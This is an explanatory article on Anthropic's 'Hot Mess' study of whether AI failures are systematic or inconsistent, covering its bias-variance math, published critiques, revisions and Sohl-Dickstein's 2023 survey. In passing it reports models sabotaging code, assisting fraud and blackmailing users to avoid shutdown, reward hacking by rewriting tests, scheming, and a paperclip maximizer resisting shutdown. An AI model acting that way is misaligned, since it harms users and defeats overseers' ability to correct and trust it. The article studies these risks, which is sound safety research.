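# Anthropic's "Hot Mess" study: whether AI failures are systematic or inconsistent

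## The question the study asks

A capable artificial intelligence (AI) system can still fail in two different ways. It can steadily and competently pursue a goal that nobody meant it to have, or it can act without serving any goal, doing one thing on one attempt and something unrelated on the next. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked which kind of failure to expect as AI systems become more capable and take on harder tasks. "Hot mess", American slang for a person or thing in obvious disarray, is their term for the inconsistent kind.

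The usual picture of consistent failure is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. Someone tells a very capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI uses up the available metal, then everything else, including people, and resists anyone who tries to switch it off, because it can't make paperclips while it is off. Every action serves the goal it was given, so the failure comes from the wrong goal rather than from a malfunction in the ordinary sense.

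Hägele and colleagues illustrate inconsistent failure with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but "gets distracted reading French poetry", and the plant melts down. This AI had the right goal but did not stick to it. If it ran the plant again, it might get distracted at a different moment or not at all. The researchers compare such failures to industrial accidents and note that humans often fail the same way.

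The difference matters because the remedies differ. A system with a stable wrong goal makes the same kind of error in every run and every copy, so the errors add up, and a capable enough system may work around its developers' safeguards. Safety research on that danger looks for hidden goals and builds restraints meant to withstand a clever opponent. Inconsistent failures are closer to what engineers already deal with in chemical plants. Developers can compare several attempts to catch errors, a monitor can halt a run that has gone off course, and the copies share no unwanted goal that would lead them to work together. Such failures can still be severe, as the meltdown in the example shows, and a second attempt is little use once the first has done something irreversible.

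### Models, agents and alignment

The systems in the study are language models, which are large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the two steps repeat until the answer is complete. This random picking is called sampling, and it means the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Each attempt is also called a sample.

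Learning to predict text is only the first step in a model's training. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the layers that developers add afterwards: more training, human feedback, filters and safety guardrails. Each layer improves the model but makes it harder to tell why the model behaves as it does. The guide quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Programmers don't write a model's goals into its code, so researchers can't read the code to find out whether it has a stable goal and mostly have to infer this from what the model does.

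A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers, sometimes at great length. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line. It takes an action, sees the result and chooses the next action, perhaps hundreds of times in one job. Long reasoning and long series of actions give a model more chances to make mistakes than a one-line answer does, which is why the study focuses so much on length.

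Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Some misalignment begins with how developers score a model's behavior during training, which strengthens whatever behavior scores well. Goal misspecification occurs when the score rewards something other than what the developers wanted. Reward hacking occurs when a model scores well in a way its developers did not intend. For example, a coding model whose score depends on passing a set of tests might learn to rewrite the tests. A more worrying possibility is scheming, in which a model hides a goal from its developers and behaves well until it has a chance to pursue that goal.

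Models do misbehave as if they had an agenda, but bad behavior in a given situation is weaker evidence of a lasting bad goal than it looks. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled material and coached whistleblowers while acting as autonomous agents. A year earlier, they had reported experimental scenarios in which models would blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown. CSIS regards blackmail or sabotage as possibly malign even when it is only a means to another end. But it considers it unproven that a model can come to hold a lasting aim of weakening human control, rather than resorting to such acts when a particular situation favors them.

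A single failure therefore doesn't show whether a model's error is systematic or inconsistent, but repeating the task helps. Suppose a model gets a multiple-choice question wrong, and a researcher asks it the same question thirty times. Its error is consistent if it picks the same wrong option every time, and inconsistent if its answers are scattered over several wrong options. The study measures this with error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from differences between attempts. It runs from 0, where all the error is consistent, to 1, where all of it is inconsistent.

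Many consistent errors don't come from a wrong goal. For example, a model that has learned the wrong date for a battle will give that date all thirty times it is asked. So low error-incoherence alone doesn't show that a model is a paperclip maximizer, and connecting the measure to the two pictures above requires a separate argument.

### Who did the work, and what they found

Alexander Hägele, of the Swiss technical university EPFL, and Aryo Pradipta Gema, of the University of Edinburgh, did the research in the summer of 2025 as part of the first Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports outside researchers on safety projects. Their co-authors were Henry Sleight of Constellation, an AI safety research center, and Ethan Perez and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein of Anthropic. The paper appeared as a preprint on 30 January 2026, followed in February by a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. It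 was also a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference.

In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein proposed a "hot mess theory" of misalignment, based on a small survey in which people judged more intelligent entities to behave less coherently. In the 2026 study, researchers tried to replace such judgments with measurements. They examined how misalignment scales with the two factors named in the study's full title, "Model Intelligence and Task Complexity", by comparing larger models with smaller ones, and long stretches of reasoning or action with short ones. They used multiple-choice exams, programming tasks, questionnaires about safety-relevant attitudes, and a set of small models that they trained themselves. The commercial models they tested were leading ones in the summer of 2025, according to a note in the blog post.

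Hägele and colleagues were much more interested in what errors look like than in how often they occur. They take for granted that larger models make fewer errors, both systematic and inconsistent, and ask which kind shrinks faster. A language model has to learn to aim at the right outcome and to consistently pursue whatever outcome it aims at. The errors that remain will tend to be competent pursuit of the wrong outcome if it learns consistency first, and inconsistent behavior if it learns the right aim first.

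The firmest result is that the longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the inconsistent share of its error. This held for every task and every model the researchers tested. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger models were more consistent in their errors in some experiments and less consistent in others, depending partly on the difficulty of the task. Giving models a larger reasoning budget made most of them slightly more consistent, but this effect was small compared with the inconsistency that appeared when a model happened to reason for longer than usual on a question. Combining many answers into one also made errors more consistent, as statistical theory predicts.

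The researchers therefore argue that if capable AI is more likely to be a hot mess than to pursue a wrong goal single-mindedly, research on reward hacking and goal misspecification becomes more important relative to research on constraining "a perfect optimizer", a system that reliably steers toward whatever goal it has. Reward hacking is itself a consistent kind of failure, but they reason that a badly chosen training goal stays dangerous even if models never develop goals of their own, because a model that learns a bad training goal well will also pursue it well. The main dispute since then has been whether the measurements support so large a conclusion.

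### Revisions after publication

Soon after the blog post appeared, RobertM (2026) criticized the study in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong. RobertM accepted that the researchers had an honest result about task length but objected to nearly everything around it. In RobertM's account, the paper gave "incoherence" a narrow technical meaning and then drew conclusions that hold only for the ordinary meaning of the word. RobertM thought the blog post was worse and suspected that a language model had written much of it. A commenter on the LessWrong post recalled "Artificial Intelligence meets Natural Stupidity", a 1976 essay about researchers who name a new quantity after a familiar human trait, experiment on the quantity, and then publish the results as facts about the trait.

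One of the study's authors soon conceded a good part of this in the same discussion, writing that a better name for what they had measured would be something like "cross-sample error-consistency". The study had not examined at least two other things that people might call coherence: how few errors a model makes, and whether its errors within a single attempt are consistent with one another. An agent might spend an afternoon steadily carrying out one wrong plan, then do the same with a different wrong plan on the next attempt. Its behavior within each attempt would look coherent, but its error-incoherence could still be high. The same author agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, "especially for superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability.

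The critic, RobertM, first wrote that coherence increased with size in "almost every experiment". After another reader, David Johnston, objected, RobertM called that claim sloppy and also made a revision, saying that in most experiments coherence "remained unchanged or increased with size".

Sohl-Dickstein later posted a longer reply saying that the blog post had changed. He wrote that it now made clear throughout that the measure concerns the make-up of a model's errors, and is separate from how many errors the model makes and how consistent its successful attempts are. He also apologized for the post, which the team had put together "much more hastily than the paper" even though more people would read it. He called parts of it sloppy and said that was his fault. He did not apologize for the paper, which he thought RobertM had misread.

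RobertM had quoted the original post at length, so its list of implications for AI safety can stand beside the current one.

| Subject | Original blog post | Current blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the results | "Our results are evidence" | "Our results are a piece of evidence" |
| Long or hard tasks | "Variance dominates on complex tasks" | "Errors are variance dominated on long tasks" |
| Larger models | "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" | "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent" |
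| Research priorities | "This shifts alignment priorities" | "We should worry relatively more about reward hacking" |
| Last item in the list | "Unpredictability is still dangerous" | "Limitations of our framework" |

("Variance" is the statistical term for the inconsistent part of the error.) The new wording on long tasks and larger models narrows a claim about models to a claim about their errors. In the last item, which is new, the researchers concede that their method needs tasks with a well-defined right answer, and that this limits what they can confidently measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives, which are what people worry about most in a scheming model. The item it replaced included the warning that "Incoherent AI isn't safe AI", which has no equivalent in the current list. The summary at the top of the post still contrasts "incoherence" with "systematic misalignment",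 as if an error had to be one or the other.

The paper's abstract changed less. The sentence on model size that RobertM quoted in February begins "Incoherence changes with model scale", and the revised one begins "Error-incoherence changes with model scale". Both versions call the effect experiment-dependent, so that caution was there before the criticism. Both also say that larger models are more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings, which was the emphasis RobertM had complained about.

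The abstract on the ICLR page for *The Hot Mess of AI* is worded differently. It uses "incoherence" without a qualifier and describes the effect of scale as "task and experiment dependent". According to that abstract, the longer models reason and act, "the more incoherent they become". The revised paper has "the more incoherent their failures become". The difference matters when reading accounts of the study because the experiments support only the narrower version. They measured how a model's errors are distributed, and a model whose few remaining errors are scattered may otherwise be very reliable.

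The abstract ends with the same forecast on the ICLR page and in the revised paper. Both versions say that AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but "are less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal". The authors gave the measured quantity a more modest name but did not narrow the prediction they base on it.

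## How the study splits error into bias and variance

Error-incoherence is based on a standard statistical method for splitting error into bias and variance. Suppose a kitchen scale shows 1,010 grams and then 1,030 grams for a bag of flour that weighs exactly 1,000. The errors are 10 and 30 grams, so their squares are 100 and 900, and the mean squared error is 500. The bias is the average error, which is 20 grams. The variance is the mean squared distance of the readings from their own average. Here that average is 1,020 grams and each reading is 10 grams from it, so the variance is 100. The square of the bias, 400, plus the variance, 100, equals the mean squared error exactly.

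Write $f$ for the result of one attempt, $y$ for the right answer and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over attempts. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big]}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[f]-y\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

To see why, write $f-y$ as $(f-\mathbb{E}[f])+(\mathbb{E}[f]-y)$ and square it. The cross term drops out because deviations from an average themselves average to zero.

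Textbook versions of this decomposition add a third term for noise in the correct answers. The researchers set that term to zero, which in effect assumes that every benchmark's answer key is correct. If the key is wrong on a question, a model that answers it correctly every time is marked wrong, and the error counts entirely as bias.

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

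For the kitchen scale, the ratio is 100/500, or 0.2. It stays the same if bias squared and variance shrink by the same factor, so it suits a study of what errors look like rather than how often they occur.

### Repeated attempts by one model

In machine learning, bias and variance usually describe a training method. A researcher trains the same kind of model many times, changing the order of the training data or another random part of the process, and the variance measures how much the finished models' outputs differ. Hägele and colleagues instead gave one finished model the same task repeatedly, without retraining it, so their variance measures how much that model's outputs differ between attempts.

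The study counts some errors as bias that the textbook analysis counts as variance. For example, an accident of training might leave a model with a false belief that another training run would not have produced. The study treats that belief as bias because the model will repeat it on every attempt.

The language models attempted each task thirty times. For each question on two multiple-choice exams, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (a broad range of school and professional subjects), the researchers used ten different random sets of example questions in the prompt and drew three samples with each set. Variance on these exams therefore includes a model's sensitivity to the choice of examples as well as the randomness of sampling. For the safety questionnaires and the coding tasks, they simply ran each item thirty times.

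### Three ways to score a multiple-choice answer

Multiple-choice answers are letters rather than numbers, so the formula has to be adapted. If there are four options and A is correct, the target is the list $y=(1,0,0,0)$. The model's answer $f$ is also a list, with one probability for each option. If the model just names B, its answer is the one-hot list $(0,1,0,0)$. The researchers considered three ways to measure how far the model's answer is from the target.

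The 0/1 error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Since there is no such thing as an average letter, the model's commonest answer takes the place of the average. Bias is 1 if the commonest answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and variance is the share of attempts that depart from the commonest answer. The pieces combine as

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+a\cdot\text{variance}$$

where $a$ is $+1$ if the commonest answer is right and $-1$ if it is wrong. The sign flips because departing from a wrong habit improves the score. (The value is exactly $-1$ only if every departure lands on the right answer, as it must with two options. With more options it can lie anywhere between $-1$ and 0.)

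Because the sign changes, the 0/1 version doesn't work for a whole exam. Suppose a model answers two questions with two options each, getting the first wrong 10% of the time and the second wrong 70% of the time. Its average error is 0.4, but its average squared bias is 0.5 and its average variance is 0.2, which add up to 0.7. Variance raises the error on the first question and lowers it on the second, so it has no well-defined share of the total. The researchers report 0/1 bias and variance separately and don't compute error-incoherence from them.

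The Brier score avoids this problem. It adds up the squared differences option by option, and it splits just as the kitchen scale's error did:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_k (y_k-f_k)^2=\sum_k (y_k-\hat f_k)^2+\mathbb{E}\sum_k(\hat f_k-f_k)^2,\qquad \hat f_k=\mathbb{E}[f_k]$$

Here $k$ runs over the options and $\hat f$ is the ordinary average of the model's answers. Both terms on the right are never negative, so they can be summed over any number of questions.

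Most of the study's main exam results use a version based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its error is the cross-entropy, which is also what language models learn to minimize when they learn to predict text:

$$\mathrm{CE}(y,f)=-\sum_k y_k\log f_k$$

Because $y$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest, this is just minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave the right option. It is 0 for complete confidence in the right answer, about 0.69 for a probability of one half, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign. This looks like a misprint, since the bias and variance terms beside it are correct.) The split is

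$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y,f)\big]=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f)}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\big]}_{\text{variance}},\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The average $\bar f$ in this formula is not the ordinary one. The two terms add up exactly only if one averages the logarithms of the probabilities, turns the results back into probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1:

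$$\bar f_k=\frac{\exp\big(\mathbb{E}[\log f_k]\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathbb{E}[\log f_j]\big)}$$

This is a normalized geometric mean. One attempt that gives an option a probability near zero drags that option's average down a long way.

One-hot answers give every option but one a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The researchers therefore smooth every answer first, replacing $f_k$ with $(f_k+\delta)/(1+C\delta)$, where $C$ is the number of options and $\delta=10^{-12}$. A confident wrong answer then has a loss of $-\log 10^{-12}$, or about 27.6, compared with only 3.0 for an answer that gave the right option a 5% chance, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many hesitant ones.

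### Ten answers, worked through

Suppose a model answers a four-option question ten times, picking one option each time, and is right nine times. With the correct option listed first, the ordinary average of its answers is $(0.9,0.1,0,0)$. The wrong answer is off by 1 on the correct option and by 1 on the option the model picked, so its Brier error is 2, and the mean error over ten attempts is 0.2. The average answer is off by 0.1 on each of those two options, so the squared bias is $0.1^2+0.1^2=0.02$. The other 0.18 is variance, and the ratio of variance to total error is 0.18/0.2, or 0.9.

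If the model is right three times and picks the same wrong option seven times, the Brier error is 1.4. The squared bias is $0.7^2+0.7^2=0.98$ and the variance is 0.42, so the ratio of variance to error is 0.3.

The KL version is more extreme. With nine right answers, the logarithm of the right option's probability averages $-2.76$ (nine values of 0 and one of $-27.6$), while the wrong option's averages $-24.87$. After rescaling, $\bar f$ gives the right option all but about one part in four billion of the probability. The bias term is practically zero, variance makes up the whole error of 2.76, and the ratio is about 1. With three right answers and seven wrong ones, $\bar f$ gives almost all the probability to the wrong option. The error of 19.34 splits into a bias term of 11.05 and a variance of 8.29, so the ratio is about 0.43.

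| Ten one-hot answers | Brier error | Squared bias | Variance | Brier ratio | KL ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 right, 1 wrong | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 | about 1 |
| 3 right, 7 on one wrong option | 1.40 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0 right, spread 4–3–3 over the wrong options | 2.00 | 1.34 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0 right, all 10 on one wrong option | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model in the third row is always wrong, and its wrong answer varies from one attempt to the next. That seems as close to a hot mess as a multiple-choice question allows, yet both of its ratios are well below those of the model that is right nine times in ten, because never choosing the right option counts as bias. Even blind guessing among four options gives a Brier ratio of only 0.5, although the blog post says a value of 1 means that errors are random. Models that are usually right and occasionally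 wrong have the highest ratios.

### Letters or probabilities

The answer format can matter as much as the formula. Suppose a model gives A, the right answer, a 70% chance and B a 30% chance. If a researcher asks for a letter, the model will answer A about seven times in ten and B the rest, and its Brier ratio is 0.7. If the researcher asks for probabilities, the model can write 0.7 and 0.3 every time, and the ratio is 0. The squared bias is 0.18 in both cases. The variance of 0.42 in the first case comes entirely from making an uncertain model pick one letter.

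For the main exam results, the researchers had the commercial reasoning models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini) give a probability for each option, so that they could express uncertainty instead of guessing a letter. o4-mini failed to follow this format most often, in at most 1.8% of its replies. The researchers also ran the exams with plain letter answers and report qualitatively the same behavior.

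The exam results on model size come from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, open-weight models that anyone can download. These models answered with a single letter. When a Gemma 3 or Llama 3 model gave a reply that the software couldn't read, the researchers substituted equal probabilities for all options. The penalty for that substitute is a bit over a third of the penalty for a wrong letter under the Brier score, but only about a twentieth under KL. The researchers note that the two scores differ slightly for this reason.

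Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object to using the KL ratio on one-hot answers. Let $p_g$ be the share of attempts that give the right answer, $p_m$ the share that give the model's commonest answer, and $L\approx 27.6$ the cost of a confident mistake. They show that, to a close approximation,

$$\text{error}\approx(1-p_g)L,\qquad \text{bias}^2\approx(p_m-p_g)L,\qquad \text{variance}\approx(1-p_m)L$$

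If the most common answer is correct, $p_m$ equals $p_g$ and the bias is zero, so all the error on that question counts as variance, whether the model is wrong on 1% of attempts or 40%. If the most common answer is wrong, the ratio is $(1-p_m)/(1-p_g)$, which gives the 3/7 in the worked case. Since $L$ cancels, a different smoothing constant would barely change the ratio.

Graham and colleagues invented answers to a three-option question and scored their incoherence with the study's released code. A model that is right eight times in nine gets 1.000, the maximum. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once gets 0.125. A model that gives the right answer four times, one wrong answer three times and the other twice gets 0.997, while one that gives each answer three times gets 0.940. So a model that leans slightly toward the right answer scores as slightly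 more incoherent than one that guesses.

Changing the formula reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Under the Brier score, the same four cases come to about 0.89, 0.11, 0.58 and 0.50, in the same order.

I think the objection is right about the word "incoherent" but weaker against the KL ratio itself. A ratio of 1 on a question means roughly that a majority vote among the model's attempts would get the question right. Such errors are easy to fix and don't suggest that the model is consistently pursuing a wrong goal, which is roughly what the researchers wanted to find out. But the ratio doesn't measure how erratic the model is.

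For a whole exam, the researchers add up the variances of all the questions and divide by the sum of the errors:

$$\text{error-incoherence of a set}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

Questions that a model always gets right add nothing to the numerator or the denominator. Questions that it always gets wrong in the same way add only to the denominator. Graham and colleagues point out that, with one-hot answers and KL divergence, the ratio is roughly the number of attempts that differ from the model's usual answer divided by the number that are wrong.

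An example with two questions and ten attempts at each shows the effect. A weak model gets the first question right seven times and always gives the same wrong answer to the second. It departs from its usual answer 3 times and is wrong 13 times, so its error-incoherence is 3/13, or about 0.23. A stronger model gets the first question wrong once and always gets the second right. It departs from its usual answer once and is wrong once, so its error-incoherence is about 1. The stronger model changes its answer less often, yet its error-incoherence is more than four times as high. Graham and colleagues argue that this effect alone could produce the study's results on model size. They also applied other measures of inconsistency to the same data, and those fell as models grew. Their argument doesn't directly apply to the commercial models' main exam results, because those models gave probabilities.

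### Pass or fail in coding tasks

The coding tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. Each task comes with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether some part of the code works. Let $y_{rj}$ be 1 if the model's code passes test $j$ on run $r$ and 0 if it fails, and let $\bar y_j$ be the test's pass rate over all runs. For a task with $T$ tests and $R=30$ runs, the split is

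$$\frac{1}{RT}\sum_{r,j}(1-y_{rj})^2=\frac{1}{T}\sum_j(1-\bar y_j)^2+\frac{1}{RT}\sum_{r,j}(y_{rj}-\bar y_j)^2$$

with the error on the left, then squared bias, then variance.

For a single test with failure rate $p$, this becomes very simple. A failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, so the error is $p$. The pass rate falls short of a perfect score by $p$, so the squared bias is $p^2$. Variance is the remainder, $p-p^2=p(1-p)$, and

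$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{p(1-p)}{p}=1-p$$

which is the pass rate. A test that the model passes 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and a test that it passes 10% of the time has 0.1. Hägele and colleagues write that taking variance's share of the error "disentangles error type and error rate". For a single pass-or-fail outcome it does nothing of the kind, since either number fixes the other.

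Over many tests with failure rates $p_j$, the ratio is

$$1-\frac{\sum_j p_j^2}{\sum_j p_j}$$

(Tests from tasks of different sizes carry different weights, which doesn't affect the argument.) If the model reruns a test chosen at random from its failures, the fraction is the chance that it fails again, and error-incoherence is the chance that it passes.

If every failure rate falls in the same proportion, the ratio of variance to total error must rise. Suppose a model fails three tests at rates of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The rates add up to 1.4 and their squares to 0.84. The summed variance is the difference, 0.56, so the ratio is 0.56/1.4, or 0.4. Halving all three rates lowers the variance to 0.49 but raises the ratio to 0.7. The model is then more reliable on every test, but variance makes up more of the remaining error.

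Improvement doesn't always work this way. With failure rates of 1, 0.2 and 0.2 on three tests, the ratio is about 0.23. If a better model always passes the last two tests but still always fails the first, its ratio is 0. Over many tests, the ratio therefore depends not only on the error rate but also on whether failures are concentrated on a few tests the model always fails or spread over tests it sometimes passes.

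The definition doesn't guarantee that variance's share of error rises on harder tasks. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thought this finding trivially obvious, reasoning that models make more mistakes on harder tasks and that mistakes are variance. But a mistake that a model repeats every time is bias. If harder tasks simply multiplied all the failure rates, variance's share would shrink, by the arithmetic above. A rising share requires failures to spread over more items that the model sometimes passes.

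A pass-or-fail score also doesn't show how an attempt went wrong. An agent that fails a test thirty times through thirty unrelated mistakes has a failure rate of 1 and therefore an error-incoherence of 0, the same as an agent that makes the same mistake thirty times. Having many tests per task helps somewhat, because different mistakes often break different tests, but it doesn't help when an agent runs out of time or messages. The researchers stopped any attempt that reached 250 messages or an hour and scored its tests as if the code had not changed, so an agent that always reaches a limit has a perfectly consistent error, even if it did something different in each attempt.

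### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

Many of the objections to the study are really objections to calling this ratio "incoherence". RobertM accused the researchers of equivocating between the word's technical and everyday meanings, and gave the examples of a rock and a broken model that gives the same answer to every question. Both have zero variance, so in the study's original terms they are perfectly coherent, although neither pursues a goal.

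Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken model, but replied that the measure is undefined for the rock until someone specifies its goal and how to compare its results with that goal. David Johnston, the reader whose objections had led RobertM to revise the post, also thought the rock was a weak example, because the study is about what happens at high capability and it hardly matters how the measure treats rocks. That is partly fair, but a low value can result from inability alone, which matters whenever small, weak models serve as the baseline for larger ones.

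RobertM's other example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is above 0.99, yet it makes hardly any errors. RobertM asked whether anyone should find it reassuring that such a model scores as highly incoherent. Sohl-Dickstein thought so, and called it "a much better position to be in". He argued that if the model pursued a goal it was not trained to pursue, that goal would differ between copies and over time. He made an exception for bad goals that training had rewarded. He treats the leftover error as a sign of the model's goals, but on an exam question it may only reflect what the model doesn't know.

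Another commenter objected that varied behavior is often best. In some games the optimal strategy is to choose moves at random, so a perfect player will act differently from game to game. Whether error-incoherence is an unfair measure of this player depends on the scoring. The player looks highly inconsistent if the answer key lists a single correct move, but if the score compares expected winnings with the best achievable, the player makes no error, so there is none to split into bias and variance.

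"Bias" has a similar difficulty. The blog post calls an error-incoherence of 0 analogous to "classic misalignment risk", but the researchers themselves divide bias into two parts:

$$\text{bias}=\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}+\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The part of bias labeled "spec" comes from goal misspecification. The part labeled "mesa" is the average gap between the model's behavior and the training objective. The researchers believe that their tasks involved no meaningful misspecification, which leaves only the "mesa" part. This part combines ignorance and lack of skill with any wrong aim. RobertM objected that bias from a lack of ability is not the same as bias from a lack of propensity. Sohl-Dickstein replied that he was confused by the distinction.

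One co-author's suggested replacement, "cross-sample error-consistency", makes clear that the measure compares attempts and concerns errors. The name is still slightly inaccurate, because the formula compares all the answers, including the correct ones. If a model is right nine times in ten, the formula compares all ten answers, even though there is only one error and no other error for it to be consistent with.

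The revised paper's change to "error-incoherence" did not satisfy everyone. In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) accepted that leading models' answers vary more on complex tasks, but called "incoherence" "a conceptual claim the measurement cannot support". She worries about what she calls epistemic drift, in which a model stays consistent and passes its tests while its answers slowly stop matching the facts. Kinne, who has founded a venture to detect such drift, argues that the study's framework cannot detect it. But the framework can do so where a current answer key exists, because drift then appears as growing bias, which is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one.

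Kinne has a point when there is no answer key, as one of the study's own experiments illustrates. The researchers removed the answer options from the safety questionnaires and let the models reply in their own words. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, then calculated the variance by measuring how widely the thirty replies to a question scattered around their average. Without a right answer to compare the replies to, they could not calculate bias or, therefore, error-incoherence.

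## A survey of human judgments about intelligence and coherence

The hypothesis behind the 2026 study comes from a post Sohl-Dickstein published on his website in March 2023, when he was a research scientist at Google Brain. He started from the argument behind the paperclip maximizer, that even a slightly wrong goal leads to disaster if the machine pursuing it is capable enough. He thought this argument assumed, without saying so, that a superintelligent machine will also be "supercoherent", which he defined as behaving much more coherently than any human or human institution. He used coherence in the ordinary sense of fitting one stable set of goals.

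He doubted this mainly because of people, who seem to be the smartest creatures on Earth yet pursue conflicting goals, change their minds and sabotage themselves. Language models didn't look single-minded to him either. When one misbehaved, it was almost never pursuing a clear goal in place of its instructions, and small changes in the wording of a prompt could change what it did. He also argued that acting only in pursuit of one goal is a very strong constraint on any system, and gets harder to satisfy as the system becomes more complex.

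He therefore proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, or, as he put it colloquially, "getting smarter makes you a hotter mess". In a footnote, he expressed the theory in terms of bias and variance, and predicted that variance would dominate when a superintelligent AI failed to do what people wanted. The 2026 study examines this bias-variance version.

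Some readers questioned whether AI safety research depends on supercoherence. Jakub Kraus, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), doubted that most researchers in the field would say they assume it. A commenter on the LessWrong page for the post *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* was already planning for AIs about as messy as humans, at least at first.

### How the survey worked

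Sohl-Dickstein wanted an experiment because he distrusted long written arguments. During his PhD in computational neuroscience, he recalled, clever theories contradicted one another for years because nobody had enough data to refute any of them. But "intelligence" and "coherence" have no agreed, measurable definitions, so he collected people's judgments of them, reasoning that the argument he was testing uses the same loose concepts.

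He recruited 14 people he knew, all of whom had a PhD or were working toward one. They had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or, most often, both. Four of them made lists, one each of well-known machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. The lists came to 60 entities. Five raters sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. (That makes 15 roles for 14 people because the person who listed the organisms also ranked by intelligence.)

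The intelligence raters had to judge an entity's capability and ignore how well the entity uses it. The coherence raters answered one question phrased in three ways: how well the entity's behavior fits the pursuit of "a single fixed utility function" (a rule that scores every possible outcome), how well it fits "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and how far the entity is "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

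To reduce bias, Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the volunteers his hypothesis, and he shuffled the order in which each rater first saw the entities. Each rater judged only one attribute, so nobody could adjust a ranking to fit a view about how intelligence and coherence are related. Other people wrote the lists, so he couldn't choose examples that suited his hypothesis.

The person who wrote the list of people was uncomfortable naming anyone as unusually stupid, so the list ran from roughly average intelligence upward. It also included fictional characters. Before anyone ranked them, Sohl-Dickstein had arranged to analyze them separately. Raters disagreed so much about the characters that he couldn't interpret the results. Some ranked them among the humans, and others gave them the lowest possible intelligence.

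### The results

Sohl-Dickstein averaged each entity's ranks and plotted coherence against intelligence. Within each of three groups (living creatures including people, human organizations, and AI models), the entities that some raters considered more intelligent tended to seem less coherent to other raters. Kraus described the correlation as strong for living creatures and AI models and moderate for organizations. Raters ranked the US Congress among the least coherent organizations.

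At the same judged intelligence, AI models ranked far below living creatures in coherence. Organizations seemed more intelligent than individual people, more coherent, or both, though at least one rater had put every organization above every individual only because they had no better way to compare them. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might explain the gap between creatures and AI models, since extra intelligence survives only if an animal uses it. He also thought that organizations' internal rules might help many people pursue one goal, in which case developers might do better to make many models work together than to make each one more powerful.

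These gaps weaken the theory in its general form. The raters judged AI models to be much less intelligent than people but about equally incoherent, so lower intelligence did not bring higher coherence in that comparison. The survey supports the pattern only within each group, and a new kind of AI system need not follow the trend seen in the AI models of early 2023.

One commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* found some odd results in the data. Only two of the five intelligence raters had placed GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, above an oak tree. The commenter also looked at the humans separately, which Sohl-Dickstein had not done in his charts, and found little support for the theory among them. Much of the interest in the theory comes from the observation that people are clever and messy. But if the pattern among living creatures comes mainly from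 the contrast between people and plants or insects, it doesn't show that smarter people are less coherent.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence, even across groups, but their coherence rankings differed widely. Sohl-Dickstein noted that the effect was still larger than the error bars on his charts, but warned that so much disagreement should make readers suspicious of what the coherence question measured. The error bars show only how uncertain each average is, so they can't show whether the six people whose rankings were averaged understood the question the same way.

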